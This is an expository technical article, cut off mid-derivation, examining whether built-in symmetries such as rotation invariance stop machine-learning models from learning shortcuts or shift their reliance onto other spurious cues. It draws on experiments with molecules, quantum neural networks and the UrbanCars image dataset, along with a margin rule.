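# Do built-in invariances prevent shortcut learning or move it elsewhere?

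## What shortcuts and built-in invariances are, and what it means for a shortcut to move

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model gets the right answers for a reason that holds only in its training data. One classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from a number of hospitals, then did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could then guess the diagnosis reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups this case with many others and defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions.

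One proposed remedy is to build known facts about the world into the model. Rotating a molecule does not change its chemistry, so a developer can design a model that gives the same output however the molecule is rotated. Such a model cannot use orientation as a shortcut. Researchers disagree about whether it just has one fewer shortcut or also relies more on the others.

### Cues, core features and ordinary training

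As a toy example of shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were in the other two corners and were smaller. The task could therefore be solved by shape, location, or the number of white pixels. The network learned to use location. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the arrangement changed. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image, could not have taken this shortcut. But counting white pixels would still have worked, because moving a star does not change how many it has.

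A *cue* is any feature of the input that carries information about the label (the answer the model should give) in the training data. The *core feature* determines the label and keeps predicting it when conditions change; in the toy task, that is shape. A cue is a *shortcut* if the model relies on it but it stops predicting the label where people use the model. Models don't always rely on misleading cues. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes experiments with five planted correlations in audio data, in which some classifiers learned a planted cue and others did not.

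Which feature counts as core depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives the example of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, where a water background is a misleading cue for classifying the bird but the core feature for classifying the habitat. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending time on water, from those that come from how people collected the data, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. More careful collection can remove the signature, but it will not remove the correlation between waterbirds and water.

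*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines shortcuts formally. It splits the input into $z_{\text{core}}$ and $z_{\text{spurious}}$. During training, $z_{\text{spurious}}$ provides information about the label beyond what $z_{\text{core}}$ provides, but during deployment it adds none. This definition is a little too narrow for some purposes, because standard training can put weight on a misleading cue even when the core feature alone predicts the label perfectly. Alavi (2026) analyses this case mathematically in *Peel, Don't Whack*.

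Ordinary training offers no protection. It consists of *empirical risk minimization* (ERM): the developer searches for the model $f$ with the lowest average error on the $n$ training examples,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $L$ measures how far the output is from the label. Nothing in the formula distinguishes the core feature from any other cue. According to *Navigating Shortcuts*, models tend to pick up the shortcut when it is easier to learn than the core feature, or when the core feature is the noisier of the two.

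### A molecule, its orientation and its size

Suppose a laboratory wants to predict whether a molecule blocks a certain enzyme. The core feature is a particular arrangement of chemical groups, which determines whether the molecule blocks the enzyme. In the laboratory's training files, most of the blockers are also large, because of what the purchasing department ordered, and most lie with their long axis along the x direction, because of a default setting in the software that prepared the files. Neither pattern will hold for the molecules the laboratory screens next year.

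The enzyme example is invented, but its software default is realistic. In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to distinguish the original molecules of QM9, a standard chemistry dataset, from randomly rotated copies. It was right 98 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the molecules had no preferred orientation. However, orientation in QM9 carries very little information about the properties they examined, less than it does in the enzyme example.

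A *group* is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, and that includes doing nothing. The rotations of three-dimensional space form a group. The *orbit* of an input $x$ is the set of everything the group $G$ can turn it into, $\{gx : g \in G\}$, which for a molecule means that molecule in every orientation. A model $f$ is *invariant* if

$$f(gx) = f(x)$$

for every $g$ and $x$. In other words, it is constant on each orbit, as *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) puts it. A model is *equivariant* if

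$$f(gx) = g\,f(x),$$

so that the output transforms along with the input. (The group may act on outputs by a different rule than on inputs; *Test-Time Symmetrization* (2026) writes $\rho(g)$ on the right-hand side to allow for this.) Whether a molecule blocks an enzyme calls for invariance. The forces on its atoms call for equivariance, since the force arrows must turn when the molecule turns.

Rotating a molecule doesn't change the distances between its atoms, so its size is the same in every orientation. A rotation-invariant model gives the same output for every orientation of a molecule, but that output can still depend on the molecule's size. Both facts follow from the definition of rotation invariance, whatever the training data.

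Developers have three ways of getting an invariant model. They can build the invariance into the architecture, for example by giving the model only the distances between atoms and never their coordinates. They can also take a model that someone has already trained and average its output over the group:

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} f(gx).$$

For an equivariant target, one undoes the transformation on each output before averaging. For a continuous group such as the rotations, the sum becomes an integral, which Zhou, Foit and colleagues (2026) approximate with randomly sampled transformations in *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics*. They also state that averaging cannot increase the expected squared error if the true answer respects the symmetry and the data favour no point of an orbit over any other. The enzyme files break the second condition because they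 favour one direction. Averaging would remove a cue that works on those files, so accuracy on them could well drop.

The remaining option is *data augmentation*, training on randomly rotated copies so that the model learns the invariance approximately. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) scored models of the forces between atoms on how exactly they respect rotation. Architectures with built-in symmetry scored above 0.98 and mostly 1.000, while models that had to learn the symmetry scored close to zero. A low score may not matter in practice, since *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) cites work in which the errors from imperfect symmetry were negligible compared with the models' ordinary errors.

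The effect of an invariance depends on when it is added. Averaging a trained model's outputs doesn't change its learned weights, so it cannot make the model put more weight on size. Architecture and augmentation act during training, when the model can learn to put weight on another feature instead of orientation.

### What can happen to the other cue

In a simple version of the enzyme problem, chemistry, orientation and size are yes-or-no features. Each agrees with the label some fraction $q$ of the time, independently of the others given the label. The model adds up the weighted features and answers yes if the total is positive. Alavi proves that for logistic regression with unlimited data, the weight on each feature is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. If training makes one feature useless, its weight goes to zero and *the other weights do not change*. Alavi makes features useless by randomizing them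 in the training examples, but an architecture that cannot represent orientation has the same effect in this setting.

Reliance can change even when the weights stay the same. The table gives the reliance on size for three versions of the training files, measured as the accuracy the model loses, in percentage points, when size becomes random.

| Files | Agreement with label (chemistry / orientation / size) | Accuracy on ordinary test data, without → with rotation invariance | Loss when size is random, without → with |
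|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% / 95% / 80% | 96.7% → 90% | 4.2 → 0 |
| B | 80% / 70% / 95% | 95% → 95% | 45 → 45 |
| C | 80% / 95% / 90% | 96.7% → 90% | 9.2 → 40 |

The symmetry guarantees that reliance on orientation drops to zero in all three versions. With files A, no other shortcut replaces it, because chemistry outweighs size once orientation is gone. With files B, size already decided every answer before the symmetry was built in and still does afterward, so the shortcut did not move to size.

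Files C show *relocation*, which is when a model relies more on one shortcut after another is removed. The weights on chemistry, orientation and size are about 1.4, 2.9 and 2.2. When size points the wrong way and the other two point the right way, the total is 1.4 + 2.9 − 2.2 = 2.1, which is positive, so the model answers correctly. Without orientation, the total is 1.4 − 2.2 = −0.8, and the model answers incorrectly. Alavi calls this the loss of accidental support, because the orientation shortcut had been correcting errors caused by the size shortcut.

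A shortcut can also move through a change in the model's weights. Suppose a single accident had produced both cues, so that orientation and size always agreed in the training files. Training with a slight penalty on large weights would split the evidence evenly between them. If orientation were then removed, size would get all of the evidence, and changing a molecule's size would change the model's total by twice as much. The independence assumption rules this case out, but real datasets may not satisfy it.

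### Measuring reliance

A model's *reliance* on a cue is the accuracy it loses when someone randomizes or reverses only that cue. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) uses a similar measure, the model's error with one variable scrambled divided by its error with that variable intact. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the error.

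A good score on ordinary test data cannot replace this measurement, because the accidental patterns in the training files are also in the test files. With rotation invariance, the models for files A and C both score 90 percent, even though one ignores size and the other uses only size. Fisher and colleagues note more generally that many models may fit a dataset almost equally well while relying on quite different variables. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help, since two causal accounts can both match all the training data but imply that different features are stable.

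The measurement is harder for molecules than for a table of numbers. Changing a molecule's size also changes its chemistry, so the laboratory would have to find test molecules whose activity differs from what their size would predict. With images, researchers can build such cases. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) pasted city and country cars onto backgrounds, next to a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the second object each matched the type of car in 95 percent of the training pictures. The researchers then recorded how far accuracy fell when only the background was unusual for the car, when only the second object was, and when both were.

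Separate figures like these are necessary because the more common summary, *worst-group accuracy*, can hide the fact that a shortcut has moved. It is the accuracy on the subgroup the model handles worst, usually the one where every shortcut misleads. Alavi trained classifiers on bird photographs with two misleading cues, the background and a watermark. Randomizing the background during training made the model much better overall, raising worst-group accuracy from 66.5 to 93.4 percent. It also left the model somewhat more exposed to watermarks, with accuracy falling from 97.3 to 93.5 percent on pictures where only the watermark misled.

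Randomizing one cue at a time can also completely miss a model's reliance on it. In another of Alavi's experiments, the images contained eight redundant shortcuts, and changing any one of them rarely changed an answer because the other seven outweighed it. Counting changed answers detected none of the shortcuts in three of five training runs, while measuring how far the model's internal score moved detected all eight. Measuring the score also distinguishes a loss of accidental support, where the effect of size on the score stays the same, from a shift of weight onto size.

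A drop in accuracy can also overstate how much a network relies on a shortcut. Lawrence and colleagues trained a network on ModelNet40, a set of three-dimensional object shapes in mostly standard poses, without adding rotated copies. It classified 78 percent of the ordinary test shapes correctly, but only 17 percent of randomly rotated ones. Most of this 61-point drop is probably due to unfamiliar orientations, and only a small part to shortcut use. A network trained only on upright chairs may fail on a tilted one whether or not orientation predicts the class. When the researchers predicted the class from an estimate of orientation alone, accuracy was 12.5 percent, compared with 8.9 percent after random rotation had removed the orientation information.

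### The views in dispute

The argument for built-in symmetry is that each symmetry a developer can identify and build in is guaranteed to rule out a class of shortcuts permanently. Geirhos and colleagues recommend hard-coded rotation invariance, or augmentation, wherever an object's orientation does not matter for its category. Others expect the remaining shortcuts to take over, and cite Li and colleagues' finding that mitigating one shortcut can amplify reliance on others. They consider files C typical and think a result like files A takes luck.

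Another approach is to learn the invariance from the data. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), for example, seeks features whose relation to the label is the same in every data source. If the laboratory had files from several sources, and size predicted activity in only some of them, IRM might discard size as well as orientation, whereas a built-in rotation symmetry could remove only orientation.

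Some researchers think that developers should leave symmetry out of the architecture and let large models learn it. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that models without built-in rotation symmetry, trained on large datasets, match the accuracy of the best equivariant ones. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024) gives this view less support. It found that augmentation made an ordinary transformer as data-efficient as an equivariant one, but the equivariant model still did better with the same amount of computation. These results concern accuracy and efficiency, and a model can match another on both while relying on different cues.

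## The view that built-in symmetry removes shortcuts

Supporters of built-in symmetry say that it makes certain shortcuts mathematically impossible, whereas other remedies depend on how training goes. For example, a laboratory that adds more varied molecules to its training data has no guarantee that the model will learn the core feature.

### Splitting a model into two parts

The argument rests on a way of splitting functions, which Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, use to work out how much a symmetry is worth. Let $f$ be any model and $\bar f$ its average over all versions of the input, as in the earlier formula for averaging a trained model's output. Then

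$$f(x) = \bar f(x) + f^{\perp}(x),$$

where the remainder $f^{\perp}$ is simply $f - \bar f$. The average is invariant. The remainder averages to zero over every orbit, because averaging $f - \bar f$ gives $\bar f - \bar f$.

Suppose, for example, that molecules are flat and can turn only within a plane. Let $r$ be a molecule's length and $\theta$ the angle between its long axis and the x direction. Suppose also that a model trained on the laboratory's files gives each molecule the score $r + 2\cos 2\theta$, which is higher for long molecules and for those lying along x. Because $\cos 2\theta$ averages to zero over a full turn, the invariant part of the score is $r$, which contains the size shortcut, and the remainder is $2\cos 2\theta$, which contains the orientation shortcut.

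An invariant model equals its own average, so its remainder is zero for every setting of the weights. Training only changes the weights, so it cannot make the model use a cue that lies entirely in the remainder, however strongly orientation predicts the label in the files.

A symmetry can remove part of a cue and leave the rest. Suppose a hospital stamps a bright mark in the top left corner of some of its scans. A model that is invariant to quarter turns cannot distinguish one corner from another, because the turns move the mark between corners. But it can still distinguish marked scans from unmarked ones, so if only the pneumonia scans are marked, the symmetry does not prevent the model from using the mark as a shortcut.

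### How much error the symmetry removes

Elesedy and Zaidi prove that dropping the remainder also lowers the expected error, and by exactly how much. They assume that the correct answer $Y$ is an invariant function $f^*$ of the input plus independent noise with mean zero. They also assume that all versions of an input are equally likely, which is not true of many real datasets. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \bar f(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f^{\perp}(X)^2\big].$$

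The proof starts from the model's error, which, leaving the noise aside, is $f - f^* = (\bar f - f^*) + f^{\perp}$. Squaring this gives a cross term, $2(\bar f - f^*)f^{\perp}$. On any one orbit, $\bar f - f^*$ is constant and $f^{\perp}$ averages to zero, so the cross term also averages to zero if all versions are equally likely. This leaves the squared error of $\bar f$ plus the average of $(f^{\perp})^2$. In the flat-molecule example, $(2\cos 2\theta)^2$ averages to 2, so averaging the model lowers its expected squared error by 2.

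For linear regression, Elesedy and Zaidi also calculate how large the remainder will be on average. Take $d$ independent, normally distributed inputs with equal variance, $n$ training examples (more than $d+1$), and noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected gain from averaging is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\dim A}{n-d-1},$$

where $\dim A$ is the number of independent directions in the space of weights that the symmetry rules out. Suppose there are 10 inputs and 31 examples. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, all ten weights must be equal, which rules out nine directions and gives a gain of $0.45\sigma^2$. If only the sign of one input doesn't matter, the symmetry rules out one direction and the gain is $0.05\sigma^2$. With 211 examples, both gains are a tenth as large.

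Orientation carries no information about the label in this regression, so there is no orientation shortcut to remove, and the gain comes from fitting less noise. But the formula for the remainder holds for any $f$, whatever data produced it. If the laboratory trained on its biased files and then used the model on molecules in random orientations, averaging the model would remove the orientation shortcut and lower its expected squared error on the new molecules by exactly the mean square of the remainder.

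But the formula compares a trained model with its own average. It does not cover a model that has the symmetry from the start of training, which may rely on chemistry and size in different proportions.

### Equal accuracy in every orientation

A further claim is that a model with the right symmetry can learn from a few orientations and work equally well in all of them. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Wang (2026) proves this for models that predict how a scene changes after an action, provided the scene's dynamics have the same symmetry. The equivariant model's error is the same in every orientation, whatever its weights or training algorithm. In Wang's experiments, an ordinary network trained on a limited range of orientations had errors about 13 times as large outside that range in two dimensions, and 17 times as large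 in three.

Error can be equal without being low. Wang writes that flat error transfers a model's competence but does not create it. In three dimensions, the equivariant model's error was about 0.43, on a scale where 1 is the error from predicting that nothing changes.

Data augmentation comes close to this but does not guarantee it. When Wang trained the ordinary network on rotated copies covering the whole group, its error in the worst orientation was still 1.06 to 1.46 times its error in the original range. In *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026), after training with the strongest rotation augmentation, the ordinary version of an image classifier varied in accuracy between 85.0 and 86.5 percent across the four quarter turns, while the equivariant version stayed between 88.4 and 88.6 percent.

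Training with augmentation can fail more badly in small networks. In *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), two-layer networks trained with augmentation alone missed an accuracy target that the equivariant model reached. Also averaging the networks' outputs over the orbit at test time let them match the equivariant model.

### Symmetries that fit the task badly or only partly

All of this assumes that the symmetry holds for the task. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9, so a model that is invariant to half turns will confuse the two. Mouli and Ribeiro (2021), in *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments*, give this example and propose a way to avoid such mistakes. The developer lists candidate symmetries, and training keeps each one unless the data contradict it. They point out that their method works with data from a single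 environment, whereas IRM needs several.

Their rule is to enforce invariance as strongly as possible while keeping accuracy on held-out data within 5 percent of the best. On the laboratory's files A and C, this rule would wrongly keep orientation, because removing it lowers accuracy from 96.7 to 90 percent. Within a single source of data, a shortcut based on orientation looks just like a task that really depends on it, so someone who knows the chemistry has to decide whether to remove orientation despite the drop in accuracy.

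Wang, Park and colleagues (2022) found in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* that it is often better to keep a symmetry that a developer can specify only roughly, although the conventional wisdom was to drop it. They call a symmetry *correct* if it turns every realistic input into another realistic input and the answer changes as the model assumes. It is *incorrect* if it produces realistic inputs for which the model's assumed answer is wrong, and *extrinsic* if it produces only inputs that never occur. For example, rotating a picture taken by a camera at an oblique angle to a table gives a view that the camera would never record.

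In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained networks to identify which of eight rotations related two pictures of three toy ducks. They altered the pictures in six ways that made the symmetry extrinsic. The equivariant network still beat an ordinary one each time, especially with little training data.

They also created an incorrect symmetry by reversing the correct answer whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. Rotating the scene can change which duck is on the left, so an invariant network must give the same answer to scenes with different correct answers. Two of the eight rotations, no turn and a half turn, are their own inverses and create no conflict. For the other six, the network can be right at most half the time. Its accuracy cannot exceed $\frac{2}{8} + \frac{6}{8}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = 62.5$ percent, and the ordinary network did better.

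The pattern was similar for simulated robot arms. With an oblique camera, the equivariant controller outperformed the alternatives on five tasks. Its performance fell as the camera tilted further, particularly from 30 to 15 degrees above the table. When the researchers randomly mirrored the camera image, which made the symmetry incorrect, the controller could barely learn.

These results are about accuracy and speed of learning, and an extrinsic symmetry gives a much weaker guarantee against shortcuts. The controller treats rotated copies of a picture alike, but rotating the objects on the table produces a picture that isn't a rotated copy of the original. The architecture therefore doesn't prevent the controller from using the objects' orientation as a shortcut.

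### A controlled test with planted cues

In *Invariance can prevent overfitting and shortcut learning in Quantum Neural Networks*, D'Ambruoso, Gramegna and colleagues (2026) tested the claim about shortcuts directly. A quantum neural network stores an image in the state of a few quantum bits, applies a series of gates with angles that are adjusted during training, and takes its answer from the average result of a measurement. They simulated a network of eight quantum bits on an ordinary computer.

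The symmetry group consisted of the eight rotations and reflections of a square. Most earlier comparisons between symmetric and ordinary quantum networks had also changed the gates or the size of the network, so it was unclear what caused any improvement. D'Ambruoso and colleagues gave all four models the same circuit layout, with 24 adjustable angles. They varied whether the circuit was equivariant and, separately, whether the whole model was invariant.

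| | Whole model invariant | Whole model not invariant |
|---|---|---|
| **Equivariant circuit** | measurement respects the symmetry | measurement breaks the symmetry |
| **Non-equivariant circuit** | average output over all eight versions of the image | output for the image as it stands |

The two models in the top row are an example of how a function splits. For the same angles, the non-invariant model's output is a constant times the sum of the invariant model's output and a term that averages to zero over the eight versions.

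The models learned four tasks: telling handwritten 4s from 5s, thin crosses from filled squares, face-on galaxies from edge-on ones, and sickle-shaped red blood cells from cells with other deformities. Each image was 16 × 16 pixels and appeared in a random pose. Each task had 40 training images, except the crosses and squares, which had 20, and the researchers repeated each experiment 15 times.

When no cue was planted, making the whole model invariant raised accuracy on new images by 11 percentage points for the digits, 10 for the crosses and squares, 6 for the galaxies and 8 for the blood cells. All four models fitted their training images about equally well, so the gain came mostly from less overfitting. Making only the circuit equivariant had no consistent effect. An equivariant circuit with a measurement that broke the symmetry overfitted as much as a circuit with no symmetry.

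A control experiment supports the explanation that the non-invariant models had difficulty learning the symmetry from a few images. When every digit was upright, the ordinary circuit overfitted less than half as much and was more accurate than the equivariant model. Its accuracy then fell to 64 percent on rotated digits.

For the shortcut tests, the researchers planted one of three cues in every training image:

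- **Corner watermark:** a small bright patch near one corner for one class, and near the corner a quarter turn away for the other.
- **Brightness gradient:** a gradual change in brightness across the image, in a direction that differed by a quarter turn between the classes.
- **Centre-or-corner mark:** a bright patch in the centre for one class, and in all four corners for the other.

Rotating an image can turn one class's watermark or gradient into the other's, but no rotation or reflection turns a central patch into four corner patches. After training, the researchers tested each model with the cue in place, with the whole image randomly rotated or reflected, and with no cue.

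The digits' random poses made the watermark's position relative to the digit uninformative. If the digits had all been upright, an invariant model could have used that position, because rotating the whole image moves the digit and the watermark together and doesn't change their relative position.

The non-invariant models were almost perfect with the watermark in place and fell to chance when the researchers moved it. On the three tasks with real images, they were also close to chance without it, so they had learned the watermark and little about digits, galaxies or cells. On the crosses and squares, which are easier to learn, they relied on the watermark only partly. Moving the watermark made no difference to the invariant models. Without it, the invariant models still did much better than the non-invariant ones on every task except the galaxies.

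The brightness gradient also had no effect on the invariant models. The equivariant circuit with the wrong measurement relied almost entirely on the gradient, even more than the ordinary circuit did. At the start of training, its measurement compared the brightness of two halves of the image, which a gradient changes. Symmetry in most of the model did not prevent shortcut learning, and the one step that broke the symmetry determined which shortcut the model relied on.

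The centre-or-corner mark is the most informative of the three cues. All four models learned it, and their accuracy fell to chance without it. This shows that the invariant models could detect small patches, so poor detection does not explain why they ignored the watermark. They used the shortcut whenever the symmetry group left the cue unchanged.

Removing the watermark from the galaxy images lowered the accuracy of the invariant models too, but the drop overstates how much they relied on it. The watermark made up a fifth of each image's encoded signal, and removing it shifted the outputs for both classes by almost the same amount. Because the outputs for the two kinds of galaxy were close together, the shift pushed many of them across the decision threshold. When D'Ambruoso and colleagues moved the threshold by the shift they had measured on the training images, accuracy returned to its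 earlier level. The invariant models were responding to the watermark's presence, which was the same for both classes, and could not use its position.

These results are good evidence that a built-in symmetry blocks the cues it moves and leaves the others available. They are weaker evidence about how much that helps in practice, because the models were tiny, the researchers ran each shortcut test only five times, and every planted cue matched the label perfectly in training. The researchers also chose the version of the crosses-and-squares task on which the equivariant model was most accurate in pilot runs, which may exaggerate the gain on that task.

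Each training set contained only one planted cue, which is a more serious limit for the question of whether shortcuts move elsewhere. Once the symmetry had ruled out the watermark, the invariant models had no other planted cue to use, and they learned the content of the images. Training on images with both a watermark and a centre-or-corner mark would have shown whether blocking one cue makes a model rely more on the other.

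### Ordinary neural networks

Two experiments on ordinary neural networks come close to this design, though none seems to match it exactly. They support the mathematical argument and also show how easily an architecture can lack its intended symmetry.

In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) put the same image patch in the top left corner for one class and the bottom right corner for the other. Their network had a single convolutional layer and then took the maximum over all positions. In theory, this made it invariant to shifts, so it should not have been able to tell the classes apart, but it classified the images perfectly. Geirhos and colleagues' remark that a convolutional network could not have used location to separate stars from moons is therefore too optimistic for standard networks.

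The network can get information about location from the edges of the image. Near an edge, a standard layer does not apply all of its filter to every pixel, so a filter can respond to a patch in one corner and miss the same patch in another. In deeper networks, this effect extends far from the edge. Kayhan and van Gemert placed small photographs at one of two locations on a black background and gradually widened the border. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, could still tell the two locations apart 128 pixels from the edge. Padding the image so that every part of the filter passes over every pixel removes the cue.

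A network meant to ignore rotation can also learn to detect it. In *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023) trained a network designed to be invariant to quarter turns to distinguish an image from its rotated copy. It succeeded perfectly with a 32 × 32 image and failed completely with a 33 × 33 image. The network's filter was 3 pixels wide and moved 2 pixels at a time. Its steps fit the larger image exactly, so it sampled the same pixels before and after a rotation. On the smaller image the steps missed one row and one column, so rotation changed which pixels it sampled. In general, invariance requires $i - k$ to be divisible by $s$ in every layer, where $i$ is the width of the layer's input, $k$ is the width of the filter and $s$ is the step.

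Networks also use such leaks when nobody trains them to. Edixhoven and colleagues trained a nominally rotation-equivariant network to classify ordinary photographs from ImageNet. During training, the last stage's deviation from exact equivariance fell at first, then rose above its initial value. They then compared networks with and without the leak. The table gives accuracy in percent on the original test images and on test images in all four orientations.

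| Dataset and test images | Ordinary network | Symmetric, with leak | Symmetric, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 93.2 | 94.8 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-10, four orientations | 52.7 | 79.2 | 93.4 |
| ImageNet, original | 70.0 | 72.5 | 72.6 |
| ImageNet, four orientations | 48.1 | 60.0 | 72.6 |

On the original images, the leak has no visible effect on accuracy or even seems to improve it. When the test includes all four orientations, the leak lowers accuracy by 14 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and by about 13 on ImageNet. As with the rotated shapes in ModelNet40, much of that drop may come from unfamiliar orientations rather than shortcuts. Still, Edixhoven and colleagues raise the possibility that networks with relaxed symmetry do better on benchmarks because they exploit unknown biases in the data.

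A developer can check for such leaks without labels by giving the finished network transformed copies of the same input and comparing the outputs. The mathematical guarantee applies only to a network that passes this test exactly, and including a layer that is equivariant on paper does not ensure that it will.

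## The view that other shortcuts take over

Some researchers expect a rotation-invariant model to rely more than an ordinary model does on a molecule's size, which the model can still use because rotation doesn't change it. The evidence they most often cite comes from photographs of cars, not from molecules.

### City cars and country cars

In the training images of UrbanCars, Li and colleagues' dataset of city and country cars, the background and a second object each match the type of car 95 percent of the time, independently of each other. Both cues therefore match in 90.25 percent of the images, only one matches in 9.5 percent, and neither matches in 0.25 percent.

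An ordinary network scored 97.6 percent on that mix. Li and colleagues then tried methods that correct for a cue if every training picture is labeled for it. One of them, group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), gives extra weight to whichever subgroup of the training data has the highest error. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost when cues were misleading.

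| Training | Only background misleads | Only second object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, second-object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both sets of labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With labels for one cue, the loss from that cue shrank, but the loss from the other more than doubled. Three other methods showed the same pattern to varying degrees. It was strongest in the method that discards pictures until the subgroups are equal in size. With labels only for the second object, that method's loss from a misleading background rose to 60.2 points.

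The results in the last column suggest the opposite. Li and colleagues tested four methods, once with labels for each of the two cues. In all eight cases, the network lost less accuracy than an ordinary one when both cues were misleading.

Methods that guess the shortcut without labels had the same problem, because networks learn the two cues at different times. After one pass through the training pictures, an ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6 percent of validation pictures and the second object in 60.6 percent. After two passes, the figures were 71.2 and 71.8 percent. Just Train Twice (JTT) retrains a network with extra weight on the pictures that an early version got wrong, so its result depends on when the early version stops training. When the early version stopped after one pass, JTT cut the background loss to 8.1 points and raised the object loss to 13.3. When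 it stopped after two, the losses were 23.3 and 5.3 points.

The effect is less clear in ordinary photographs. In ImageNet, many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. Adding a watermark to the test pictures raised an ordinary network's accuracy on cartons by 30 points. When Li and colleagues retrained the last layer on pictures with altered textures, the watermark's effect grew to 36 points, but ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures of cartons, so the increase amounts to three pictures. Retraining on randomly watermarked pictures cut the effect to 14 points, while misleading textures and backgrounds lowered accuracy about as much as before, so reducing a network's reliance on one cue does not always increase its reliance on others.

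Li and colleagues also proposed training a separate last layer on each kind of altered picture and combining the layers' predictions. This reduced the three UrbanCars losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, but the developer has to know both cues in advance. *MiMu* (2025) describes a later method for reducing several shortcuts at once, but still lists their interaction as an open question.

### The margin rule

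Alavi explains the pattern in the simple setting used earlier for the enzyme problem. There, a feature that agrees with the label a fraction $u$ of the time gets a weight that Alavi calls its *salience*:

$$s = \ln\frac{u}{1-u}.$$

Alavi calls a cue *covered* if training randomizes it. An architecture that cannot represent the cue has the same effect here, so built-in invariance is the case where every cue that the symmetry moves is covered without error. (A symmetry that removes only part of a cue, as with the bright mark on the hospital scans, covers only that part.)

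Take an input whose core feature points to the right label. Its *margin* is

$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{helpful}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j,$$

where both sums include only uncovered shortcuts. The model classifies the input correctly if and only if $M$ is positive.

In the laboratory's files A, chemistry has 90 percent agreement and a salience of 2.197, orientation has 95 percent and 2.944, and size has 80 percent and 1.386. The table gives the margin for each combination of misleading cues.

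| Misleading cues | Nothing covered | Size covered | Orientation covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.53 | 5.14 | 3.58 | 2.20 |
| Only orientation | 0.64 | −0.75 | 3.58 | 2.20 |
| Only size | 3.76 | 5.14 | 0.81 | 2.20 |
| Both | −2.13 | −0.75 | 0.81 | 2.20 |

Suppose the laboratory deals with size first, by buying molecules until large ones are equally common among blockers and non-blockers. Before the purchase, a molecule with a misleading orientation but a helpful size had a margin of 2.197 + 1.386 − 2.944 = 0.64, so the model classified it correctly. Afterwards, its margin is 2.197 − 2.944 = −0.75, and the model misclassifies it. If the laboratory builds in rotation invariance instead, every margin in the column is positive.

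Both models give orientation a weight of 2.944, so the second has only lost accidental support. Measured reliance on orientation still rises sharply. Randomizing orientation lowers the first model's accuracy by 11.7 points and the second's by 45 points.

In general, covering a helpful shortcut $j$ turns a correct answer into a wrong one exactly when $0 < M \le s_j$. The model is right on every combination if the core's salience exceeds the total salience of all uncovered shortcuts. Covering the most salient shortcuts first meets this condition soonest. A developer who builds in a symmetry can't choose this order, because the group determines which cues are covered. Rotation invariance works well on files A because orientation happens to be the strongest shortcut there.

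A similar rule applies when every feature, including the core, predicts the training labels perfectly. The salience formula would then give infinity, so Alavi uses an earlier result that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, slowly approaches the weights that separate the two classes by the widest margin. With those weights, a feature's salience is the square of its magnitude in the input. A bright watermark can therefore outweigh a faint core feature that is just as reliable.

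Alavi checked the logistic version by fitting models to 100,000 simulated examples at a time. The rule correctly predicted whether accuracy on a subgroup would rise, fall or stay the same in 99.4 percent of 19,200 comparisons. When Alavi randomized cues in only half of the training examples, the models still gave those cues some weight, and only 35 percent of the predicted drops occurred. A built-in symmetry removes its cues completely, so it should produce these drops more reliably than augmentation that randomizes cues in only some examples.

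### When the weight on another cue rises

The weights in the margin rule stay the same because the features are independent given the label. Real cues often share a source, so this independence may not hold. The consequence is easiest to see in linear regression.

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two cues, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation $r$. Suppose the best prediction of the answer is $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, so that

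$$y = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + e,$$

where the error $e$ is uncorrelated with both cues. If the model can use only $x_2$, its best weight is the covariance of $x_2$ with $y$:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_2, y) = b_1\operatorname{Cov}(x_2, x_1) + b_2\operatorname{Var}(x_2) = b_2 + r\,b_1.$$

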